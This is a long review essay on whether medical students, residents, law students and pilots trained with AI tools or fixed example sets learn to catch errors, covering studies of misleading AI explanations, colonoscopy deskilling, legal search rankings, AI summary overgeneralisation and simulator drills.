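In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 25 exam-style questions to 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital training. A third worked alone, a third saw correct AI-generated explanations, and a third saw explanations that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The wrong explanations often drew a false conclusion from true medical facts.

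*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) reports that students working alone got 21% of the questions right, those given correct explanations got 23%, and those given misleading explanations got 9%. In the misled group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the misleading explanation argued for, compared with 25% in the group working alone. Across all questions, the misled students chose that option about 64% of the time, and the students working alone chose it about 20% of the time.

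A student guessing among five options would also get about 20% right, so the students had little knowledge to check the AI against. The trial mainly shows that a fluent explanation can steer people who don't know the answer.

It is harder to see why correct explanations didn't help. If students followed a wrong explanation 64% of the time, they should have followed a correct one about as often, but only 23% of their answers were right. Perhaps the correct explanations covered the relevant medicine without pointing as clearly to one option as the wrong ones did. Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good, but this result may depend on how they worded the explanations.

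An accurate explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI, which sometimes included an explanation in words or pictures. Explanations in words led people to rely on the AI too much, and correct explanations misled them into agreeing with wrong advice. For example, an AI's draft report might accurately describe a normal heart and clear lower lungs but miss a small collapsed lung and conclude that the X-ray is normal.

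### Why the same explanations help and harm

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested students who knew more. The 257 participants were in their fourth to sixth year at a medical school in Wuhan, China, and got 62% of a set of prescription questions right on their own. For each of 15 more cases, they divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and divided the points again. The model was right on 73% of the questions. Half the students also saw its explanations.

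The table shows the average share of points that students gave the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, all students | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI right, student's first choice wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| AI wrong, all students | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI wrong, student's first choice right | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right more often than wrong, they raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall. They did the most harm when a student first chose the right drug and the AI gave reasons for a wrong one, which is when an overseer needs to keep their own answer.

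Khanna and colleagues attribute both effects to how a language model writes explanations. It writes a justification for whatever answer it has reached, and the justification reads equally well whether or not the answer is true. People tend to hesitate and hedge when they explain something they are unsure of, so listeners have learned to treat a fluent explanation as a sign of knowledge. With a language model, this habit leads them to give extra weight to wrong answers as well as right ones.

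In the paper's model of this habit, the belief a student ends up with in the AI's answer is

pμw / [pμw + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4]

p is the probability the student assigned to that answer beforehand, μ is the AI's accuracy, and w is the extra weight that a persuasive explanation adds. Without an explanation, w is 1. The 4 is the number of other options, which the model treats as equally likely when the AI is wrong.

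Suppose a student gives the correct drug a probability of 50% and another drug 20%. Without an explanation, the student's probability for the correct drug rises to 92% if the AI recommends it and falls to 17% if the AI recommends the other drug. With an explanation that doubles the weight the student gives the recommendation, the figures are 96% and 10%.

Even without an explanation, then, a student who reasons perfectly will usually believe the AI's wrong answer, because the AI is right more often than the student. To do better, the student would need to know which kinds of prescription the AI gets wrong, and neither its average accuracy nor a fluent explanation provides that.

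Some students saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, while others saw a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities gave the correct drug 18.2% of their points without explanations and 11.6% with them. For students who saw a single recommendation, the figures were 10.4% and 7.3%. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made explanations more harmful, because explanations lowered the correct drug's share by 6.6 percentage points rather than 3.1. But students who saw probabilities did better with or without explanations, so showing the AI's uncertainty seems to have helped when the AI was wrong, although explanations cancelled part of the benefit. These students did slightly worse when the AI was right.

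An exploratory analysis found the largest loss among students who had done well on their first answers but were unsure of them. When the AI was wrong, explanations cut the share of points these students gave the correct drug from 22% to 10%. They had reason to doubt the AI but too little confidence in their own judgment to reject a good argument.

### Experience and AI training

Doctors with more experience may be harder to mislead. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study of skin conditions by Orson Xu and colleagues. In the study, AI explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Their resistance increased with clinical experience and didn't come from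 general medical knowledge alone, which is a reason to be concerned about students.

However, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), a preprint of the research, reports that when the AI was wrong, both clinicians and the public did worse if they saw its suggestion first.

Other trials found that wrong advice did mislead doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

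About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about twice as large.

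The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect physicians. It can't show whether the training helped at all, because there was no untrained group. There was also no group without AI, and the physicians who received error-free recommendations had correct answers available to them, so part of the gap may come from help that the others didn't get. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested behavioural nudges on 72 AI-trained physicians in a later trial.

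Planted errors can differ from a real AI's errors, which often follow a pattern. An earlier trial came closer to testing a blind spot by using models with a systematic bias. One, for example, based its diagnosis on low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw a biased model's output, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Explanations that highlighted the irrelevant feature the model was using didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

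### Trainees who did better than the AI

Students who use an AI can also end up more accurate than it is. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) asked 68 students in Marburg, Germany, to diagnose three written cases of joint and immune disease. Half looked things up online, mostly with Google Search and medical reference sites. The other half did the same, then consulted ChatGPT and answered again. The students with ChatGPT got 77.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for the other students and 71.6% for ChatGPT's first suggestions.

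ChatGPT made almost all of its errors on one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. It usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins in childhood. The counts below, calculated from the reported percentages, separate that case from the other two.

| Correct diagnoses | Rheumatoid arthritis case, out of 34 | Other two cases, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Students without ChatGPT | 19 | 14 |
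| ChatGPT's first suggestion | 6 | 67 |
| Students with ChatGPT | 18 | 61 |

On the other two cases, the students with ChatGPT did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone. They beat it overall because many of them kept the right answer on the case it got wrong. An overseer needs this kind of independent knowledge, and the students had it because rheumatoid arthritis was the disease they already knew best.

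However, ChatGPT also led some students to abandon a correct diagnosis. Before consulting it, 25 of the 34 students had correctly diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis, and afterwards only 18 did. The number who chose juvenile arthritis rose from one to 13. Two students knew enough to ask ChatGPT about the age limit for juvenile arthritis. That one question was enough to expose the error, and they kept their correct diagnosis.

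Across all three cases, students reached the right diagnosis 14 of the 29 times ChatGPT was wrong. That is a good result for beginners, but it comes mostly from one disease they could recognise unaided. Students without ChatGPT rarely diagnosed the other two correctly, so if ChatGPT had been wrong about one of those, students would probably have caught far fewer errors.

Radiology residents have also resisted large AI errors. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, had eight residents in Brescia, Italy, rate the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. Five experienced radiologists agreed that an error of up to 2 points was acceptable. The residents rated 50 X-rays alone, 50 with an AI they could consult, and 50 with the AI's score always visible. Their errors were smaller with the AI than without it.

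When the AI was wrong by 2 to 3 points, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. Beyond 3 points, third-year residents' errors levelled off and first-year residents' errors declined. Savardi and colleagues describe this as resilience, and it shows that the residents weren't simply copying the AI.

But on X-rays where the AI was off by more than 3 points, the residents were still off by an average of 2.75 points when its score was always visible and 2.88 when they could choose to consult it, both outside the acceptable range. The residents rated different X-rays in each condition, so the study can't show how they would have scored those images without the AI. It suggests people notice when an AI is wildly wrong but tend to miss its moderate errors. A small collapsed lung labelled "normal" looks more like a moderate error.

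A real AI can still do more good than harm, even if it sometimes leads trainees to abandon a correct answer. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, first-year residents read children's X-rays with and without an AI. With the AI, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a right one in 1.5%. They missed 129 fractures without the AI and 100 with it.

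Supervision might improve this balance. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, contrast Teng's trial with a study by Xin and colleagues, who surveyed 372 senior medical students over 12 months of hospital training in which the students used AI tools under the supervision of experienced clinicians. Those who engaged more with the tools later reported better knowledge of AI, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. But these scores were self-reported, and nobody tested whether the students could catch an AI's errors.

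### More confident, hardly more accurate

An AI can weaken human review even when it doesn't change the reviewer's answer. A radiologist who is unsure about an X-ray may look again, ask a colleague or order a scan, and any of these could reveal an error. If the radiologist's first reading is wrong and the AI's agreement removes the doubt, the radiologist signs the wrong report without taking any of those steps.

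In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents in Craiova, Romania, read mammograms of 223 breasts, for a total of 2,230 readings. The residents rated each breast from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they looked at the same images again, with an AI's findings and their own earlier ratings in front of them.

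The residents changed their BI-RADS rating in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. In 325 readings, they changed their confidence but not their rating, and in 83% of these they said the reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. They said only 5.5% of the time that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

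The residents' exact agreement with two expert breast radiologists barely changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%, yet the share of readings they gave a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70% to 81%. If a clinic had sent every reading with lower confidence to a senior radiologist, the number sent would have dropped from 668 to 418, even though the residents disagreed with the experts almost as often as before.

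Some of the extra confidence was justified. Doctors usually consider a biopsy when a breast is rated 4 or 5. When the experts gave one of these ratings, residents did too 72% of the time before seeing the AI's findings and 82% afterwards, with no increase in false alarms. But 80 of the 216 ratings they changed moved further from the experts' rating.

Residents also changed their BI-RADS ratings when the AI reported no findings, lowering them 67 times and raising them 12 times. Lowering the rating is often right, but an AI with a blind spot for one kind of tumour will also report no findings when that tumour is present. A resident who had noticed something suspicious might then lower the rating or stop worrying about it.

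The study can't show how much of the change the AI caused. No group reread the images without the AI, and a second look can by itself make people more confident. The researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's findings, and they compared the residents' readings with expert opinion, not with biopsy results.

In the trials with students, confidence stopped being a sign of whether an answer was right. In Teng's trial, average confidence on a three-point scale was 1.42 for students working alone and about 1.9 for both groups with explanations. Misled students were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Khanna and colleagues also found that explanations made students more certain even when the AI was wrong.

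In the rheumatology trial, more confident students were more likely to be right before they used ChatGPT, but not afterwards. Their average confidence of 7 out of 10 was fairly close to their accuracy of 77.5%, so they weren't overconfident on the whole, but their confidence no longer showed which diagnoses needed checking. Such confidence would also be a poor way to settle disagreements between a person and an AI, because a person whose confidence comes from the AI adds little evidence of their own.

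### Colonoscopy after the AI arrived

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what doctors did without the AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the live video. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

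The study compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

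The researchers used existing records and did not randomly assign doctors or patients to groups, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, adds that the mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could also explain the result.

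According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that detection fell most at centres that had started with higher rates. AI may affect even the best doctors, but chance alone could produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will often do worse in the next three.

It is not yet settled whether doctors do worse without AI after getting used to it. The October 2026 review searched for direct evidence that they do and found only the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, followed doctors with different levels of experience forward in time, a stronger design than looking back at records. It counts colonoscopies that find any polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is only a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate because not every polyp is an adenoma.

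If the Polish result is real, it is deskilling, since every doctor in the study had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It doesn't show that they inherited the AI's errors. Doctors who have come to rely on the AI's markers might search less carefully and miss adenomas of every kind, while doctors with inherited blind spots would mainly miss the kinds the AI misses. Researchers could distinguish the two by running the AI on recordings of the unaided procedures and having experts look for adenomas that both the doctor and the AI missed.

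The same before-and-after comparison wouldn't detect never-skilling in trainees, because a doctor who learns colonoscopy with the AI on from the first day has no earlier detection rate to compare with. Researchers would have to turn the AI off and compare these doctors' detection rates with those of doctors who had done as many procedures but had learned without it.

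## What do lawyers learn from ranked and summarised cases?

Law students were learning from software-ranked material long before chatbots arrived. Courts in the United States follow earlier decisions, so much of a lawyer's work is finding past cases that bear on a client's problem, and lawyers now do this in online databases. Students see many lists of search results during their training, and they learn what a relevant case looks like partly from these lists.

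### How a search becomes a list

*The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Mart, 2017) describes how six American legal databases worked. The companies treat the details as trade secrets, so the paper relies on their promotional material, help pages and emails. Suppose a student searches for "right to receive information", a small area of constitutional law about the rights of readers and listeners. The software typically drops unimportant words, adds variants of the others and checks whether any of them form a known legal phrase. It then scores the cases that match. Depending on the database, a case may score higher if the search words appear close together, if later cases cite it often, if it is recent or if earlier users showed interest in it. Westlaw, one of the two oldest services, also uses headings and notes written by its editors.

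Small design choices can greatly change search results. One of Mart's searches in Westlaw returned 2,920 cases when the user chose the court before searching, but four when the user searched first and then filtered by court. Rankings based on citations can also reinforce themselves, because lawyers read and cite the cases at the top, which helps keep them there.

An experienced lawyer may notice that an important case is missing from the list, but a novice usually can't. The novice may assume the first ten cases are the ones that matter, which is a form of selection neglect. Mart cites studies of web searches which found that most people don't look past the first page of results. Users can see even less of how newer AI tools choose. Niedringhaus (2026), in *Can your AI Think Like a Lawyer?*, complains that users know little about what these tools prioritise or what information their answers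 are based on.

### Six databases, six lists

In 2013 Mart ran the "right to receive information" search in four databases. Google Scholar's top ten results were all Supreme Court decisions, most famous. Westlaw's list had four Supreme Court decisions and several from lower courts, including four about disputes over public libraries. A student who used Google Scholar might have learned of the right as a grand constitutional principle, while one who used Westlaw would also have seen courts apply it to whether a library may turn someone away. Of the 40 results, 28 appeared on only one list, and 16 of those were relevant.

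Mart then ran 50 searches in six databases, limiting each search to one court's published decisions so that all six databases were searching almost identical collections. On average, 40% of the cases in a database's top ten appeared in no other database's top ten, and only about 7% appeared in all six. Based on the full set of figures, a lawyer who ran one search in all six databases would see roughly 37 different cases, compared with ten in a single database. *Mysterious Search Algorithms* (Library Innovation Lab, 2023) used Mart's data to compare just the two main rivals, Lexis and Westlaw, and found that 72% of the cases appeared in only one of them.

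Some of the unique cases were irrelevant, so missing them did no harm. Research assistants judged 67% of Westlaw's top ten results relevant, 57% of Lexis's and 40–45% of the other four databases'. These judgments are rough, since the assistants agreed only moderately and Mart asked them to count as relevant any case that might be worth a second look.

Differences between databases offer some protection, because lawyers who learned on different ones are less likely to have the same gaps. That protection could shrink as AI answers replace ranked lists, because competing legal products can run on the same few language models. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics and found that nearly all of them produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. Newer models tended to produce a wider range, as did models that looked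 up documents before answering, which many legal AI tools do.

Mart compared lists of search results and did not study how lawyers use them. The study shows that a student's choice of database strongly affects which cases they see first, but not that they overlook the others. A student may also run several searches, follow citations from one case to the next or read a textbook. Rankings also change over time. When Mart repeated the 2013 search in 2016, seven of Lexis's top ten cases were new to the list, although all seven had already been in the database three years earlier.

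### Do an index's categories limit lawyers' arguments?

Concern about such tools predates online ranking. Delgado and Stefancic's *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?*, first published in 1989, argues that commercial indexes make legal research easier but confine it to channels set in advance. Lawyers who search under existing headings find familiar kinds of argument, so they struggle to come up with new ones, and legal reform becomes hard even to imagine.

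Westlaw's headings, which date from the 1890s, show how this could work. They divide contract law into topics such as how a contract forms, how courts interpret it and what counts as a breach. A lawyer whose problem fits one of these headings will find cases quickly, but if the problem is new, the useful cases may be scattered under headings the lawyer wouldn't think to check. Mart cites complaints that the traditional system sometimes hindered researchers in developing fields such as civil rights more than it helped them.

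The argument is plausible, but Delgado and Stefancic did not measure how often this happens. The effect would also be hard to isolate, because law schools teach contracts under much the same headings, so lawyers might think in these categories even if they had never opened an index. Mart also points out that many lawyers did not use publications with Westlaw's headings. To separate the influence of the index from that of law school, researchers could give students the same unusual problem with different research tools and compare their arguments.

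Westlaw and Lexis, which have the longest-established classification systems, returned the most relevant cases in Mart's study. Mart suggests that these old categories helped, along with the companies' many secondary sources and long records of user searches. The relevance scores may also favour the old categories somewhat, because the assistants who judged relevance had probably learned law under similar headings.

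### What a summary leaves out

Many newer legal tools retrieve documents and then write an answer based on them. The reader gets a ranking and a summary in one step, and may never look at the cases that ranked too low to be summarised.

The most detailed evidence on what AI summaries omit comes from summaries of scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that had broadened a conclusion by applying a finding about particular patients to patients in general, putting a past result in the present tense, or turning a description into a recommendation. In one case, the original text reported that two doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people who were on certain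 other treatments or none, with no effect on body mass index. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion after a model summarised them. Only 20 of the originals had one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
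|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in three of these four models. None of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. For full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

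Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly responsible. People who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which would teach the model to leave out qualifications. Later readers would then get overconfident summaries because of the raters' preferences.

These figures count broader wording, not false statements, and some of the broader conclusions may well be true. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently. The study also didn't test how readers interpreted the summaries. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpreted unquantified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently, so the same sentence may mislead some readers more than others.

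Missing qualifications could do at least as much harm in law, where one fact often decides a case. In a class exercise that Mart wrote, a three-person hospital committee hires an accountant, and a year later one of its members fires the accountant, who sues for discrimination. The hospital cites earlier cases in which the employee lost because the same person had done both the hiring and the firing. The accountant's lawyer will want to know whether anyone in those cases had made both decisions alone. A student who learned the rule from a summary that said only "no discrimination where the same person hires and fires" might not think to ask. Researchers could test this with court opinions by counting how often AI summaries omit such facts and checking whether students who read the summaries then miss the arguments that depend on them.

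### Learning from answers instead of sources

Even an accurate summary may teach less than the sources would. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who learned about a topic from either an AI's answers or web links and then wrote advice on it. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had learned. They found the advice based on AI answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025). Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to effort, because people who read web pages have to find, compare and combine information themselves, which an AI does for its users.

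PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay didn't depend on how good their advice was. They therefore had less reason to read carefully than a student facing an exam. The experiments also measured the quality of advice, not whether people could spot an AI's mistake. Someone with shallow knowledge would probably be worse at spotting mistakes, but wouldn't necessarily share the AI's particular errors.

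AI answers can also be better than the teaching they replace. Salinas et al. (2026) had law professors compare answers to contract-law questions without knowing whether an AI or another professor had written them. The professors preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to their colleagues' in an average of 76% of comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*.

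A student who learns from such an AI would probably see fewer bad answers. But if the harmful 3.5% were concentrated in one area of law, everyone who asked the model about that area could form the same misunderstanding. The study compared the answers but did not test students who had learned from them.

### Law students, with and without the AI

Several randomised trials have given law students an AI, but most tested only how well the students worked while they had it. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools on 127 students and found that students' work improved in four of six tasks. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two with no AI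 (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The unaided tasks served as a comparison, so the trial can't show what students had learned from the AI.

In a 2026 trial that did take the AI away, Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues gave about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota the unfamiliar topic of restrictions that stay attached to an object when it changes hands (*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*). Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the trial's four stages.

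| Stage | Time allowed | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Write a memo that combines five sources into one legal rule | 75 minutes | Half the students |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Write a second memo that applies the rule to a client's case | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone |

The students with AI had instructions to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis, check it against the sources and ask follow-up questions. Their first memos were 50–70% better than the other group's, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Later, without the AI, these students did no worse on the multiple-choice questions and wrote better second memos. The researchers had predicted that they would do worse, because they would have thought less about the material.

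Schwarcz's explanation, in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, is that the AI helped students understand the rule and that they retained this understanding. The advantage on the second memo disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of each student's first memo.

The AI group may have written better second memos because they had better notes, even if they understood the rule no better than the other students. Students could consult their first memo while writing the second, and the AI had helped this group write their first. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of what students had learned, because nobody had notes, and the reported result there is only that the AI did no harm.

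Time pressure, along with the instruction to check the AI's work, may help explain why this trial came out so differently from Melumad and Yun's experiments. A reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that students without AI could hardly have absorbed the sources in 75 minutes. With a full day to read, they might have caught up with the AI group or overtaken it.

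The trial is good evidence that using an AI for an hour doesn't necessarily weaken a student's unaided work soon afterwards. It provides little evidence about never-skilling, since the students had already spent at least a year learning to read cases, and Schwarcz remains wary of first-year students using AI too early. It also didn't test whether students inherit an AI's blind spots, because it didn't focus on points that the AI got wrong. If the AI had left an exception out of the rule and the student hadn't noticed, the student would have carried that gap from the first memo into the second.

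The final stage comes closer to an overseer's work, because students had to decide which of the AI's changes to accept. Weak memos often improved, but some of the strongest got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with only 20 minutes missed small changes in wording that made their arguments less precise. Part of the decline could also be chance, as with the colonoscopy centres that started with the highest detection rates. Everyone used the AI at this stage, so there was no comparison group that revised without it.

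### Cases that don't exist

In the best-known failures to check an AI's legal work, a lawyer cites a court case that a language model made up. Midwest Frontier AI lists several lawyers who got into trouble after using AI. A Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern was temporarily suspended. Lawyers in New York and Iowa used AI because they lacked access to paid databases, and courts fined them. In 2026, a federal prosecutor in North Carolina resigned after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing.

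Such incidents show that lawyers, including experienced ones, sometimes file AI-written work without checking it, but not that training on AI-selected material caused the failure. The prosecutor had a 30-year career and must have learned the job long before chatbots existed. In several of these cases, haste or a missing subscription is a simpler explanation. We also hear only about the lawyers who get caught, so we can't tell from these incidents whether lawyers who trained with AI make this mistake more often than others.

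Checking whether a case exists also takes little legal skill, since anyone can look it up in a reliable database. A second AI is a poor substitute for the database. Midwest Frontier AI reports that Google's AI summaries have described nonexistent cases when given only the citation, even when the ordinary search results included a court order criticising a lawyer for citing that case.

An inherited blind spot would more likely involve a real case that the lawyer misunderstands or never finds. Checking that the cited cases exist would not reveal the error. Someone would have to read the opinion and notice that the summary had dropped a condition, or know of a better case that the search had ranked too low. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for such mistakes, but may also miss them if they learned the area from the same summaries.

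## What does aviation show about training on a fixed set of examples?

Pilots have long trained on standard sets of emergencies, and baggage screeners on standard sets of X-ray images. The studies described here show how people who perform well on the cases they practised handle a case left out of their training. An overseer whose training skipped an AI's blind spot would be in a similar position. No AI chose the training material in these studies, so they can't show whether learners inherit an AI's errors.

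### A familiar emergency in an unfamiliar form

In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams published a test of 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies in the form they had practised, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the same emergencies arose in ways they had not practised, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

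The emergencies were a stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports that the researchers' measures included how long pilots took to detect and correct the problem, how much height they lost and how often they recovered. Surprised pilots took longer to respond and followed the procedures less well.

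In ordinary drills, pilots often know which emergency is coming and when. Clewley and Nixon (2020), in *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge*, point out that such drills may seem to teach pilots to recognise an emergency but don't require them to do so. A teaching file that puts all the collapsed lungs under one heading has the same weakness, because the resident practises describing a collapsed lung but not noticing one.

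Casner's test changed the form of the emergency and also took pilots by surprise, so it can't fully separate the effects of the two. *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise* (Kinney, 2018) tracked pilots' eye movements during expected and unexpected events. In an unexpected engine failure, pilots' attention narrowed and their hearts beat faster, suggesting they were startled. In an unexpected stall, their eye movements suggested they hadn't recognised what was happening. Performance didn't differ significantly between university students, private pilots and commercial pilots, though the simple simulator may have given the commercial pilots little chance to use their experience.

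Standard drills are still valuable, as the 18 faultless performances show. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in a recent five-year period, and attributes much of the drop to training. Safer aircraft must have contributed too. The remaining accidents often begin with something the crew didn't expect. In 2009, for example, a Colgan Air crew reacted to an unexpected stall by pulling back on the controls, which made the stall worse, and the plane crashed near Buffalo, New York.

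### Practising the same faults with more variety

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether varied practice prepares pilots better for surprises. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with a propeller on each wing. If one engine fails, the other pushes the plane to one side. The pilot can counter this with the controls, but below about 80 knots the controls are too weak.

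Each pilot practised 14 short runs with an engine failure or a rudder failure. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same few runs in blocks. For the other ten, the type of fault, its timing and the wind kept changing, and they knew only that something would go wrong. After the first run of each pair, they learned what had failed and how to respond.

The main test combined faults that the pilots had practised separately. The right engine slowly lost power during take-off from an unfamiliar airport, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had never practised landing with both faults. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the others lost control in the air. As they slowed to 80 knots, pilots with predictable practice were using about three times as much power on the working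 engine as those with varied practice, which pushed the plane further to one side.

Both groups had flown the same number of runs, so the amount of practice doesn't explain the difference. But the experiment changed both the variety of the runs and how much pilots knew in advance, so it can't show which mattered more. The groups were small, and the pilots practised for about half an hour and were tested soon afterwards.

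Varied practice improved how pilots handled the faults, but it is less clear whether they identified faults sooner. In the main test, both groups took a little over 20 seconds on average to name the engine failure. For the rudder failure, the averages were 11 seconds with varied practice and 24 with predictable practice, but only 12 of the 20 pilots named it and the difference was not statistically significant. In another test, the airspeed reading gradually fell below the true speed, a problem neither group had practised. Both took about two minutes to identify it, with no significant difference. This suggests that practising many versions of one AI error may not help an overseer much with an unrelated one.

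### Familiar guns and unfamiliar guns

Baggage screening resembles radiology more closely, because screeners look for rare objects in cluttered X-rays. Smith and colleagues (2005) had people search complex images for members of categories such as guns, knives or scissors. The same target images repeated until the researchers replaced them with new ones from the same categories. University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) reports that detection improved while the images repeated and dropped sharply when new ones appeared. The same happened with abstract shapes.

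British aviation security had seen this pattern among working screeners, whose scores on test images rose steadily until someone replaced the images, and then fell sharply. The screeners had apparently learned to recognise particular guns and knives better than guns and knives in general. Smith said this observation was the main reason for the experiments.

McCarley, Kramer and colleagues used eye tracking to find out what people learn from such practice. Sixteen young adults searched X-rays of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions. They got better at recognising a knife once they looked at it, but no better at directing their eyes to it. According to a University of Illinois press release, the improvement didn't carry over when the researchers changed the sizes of the knives.

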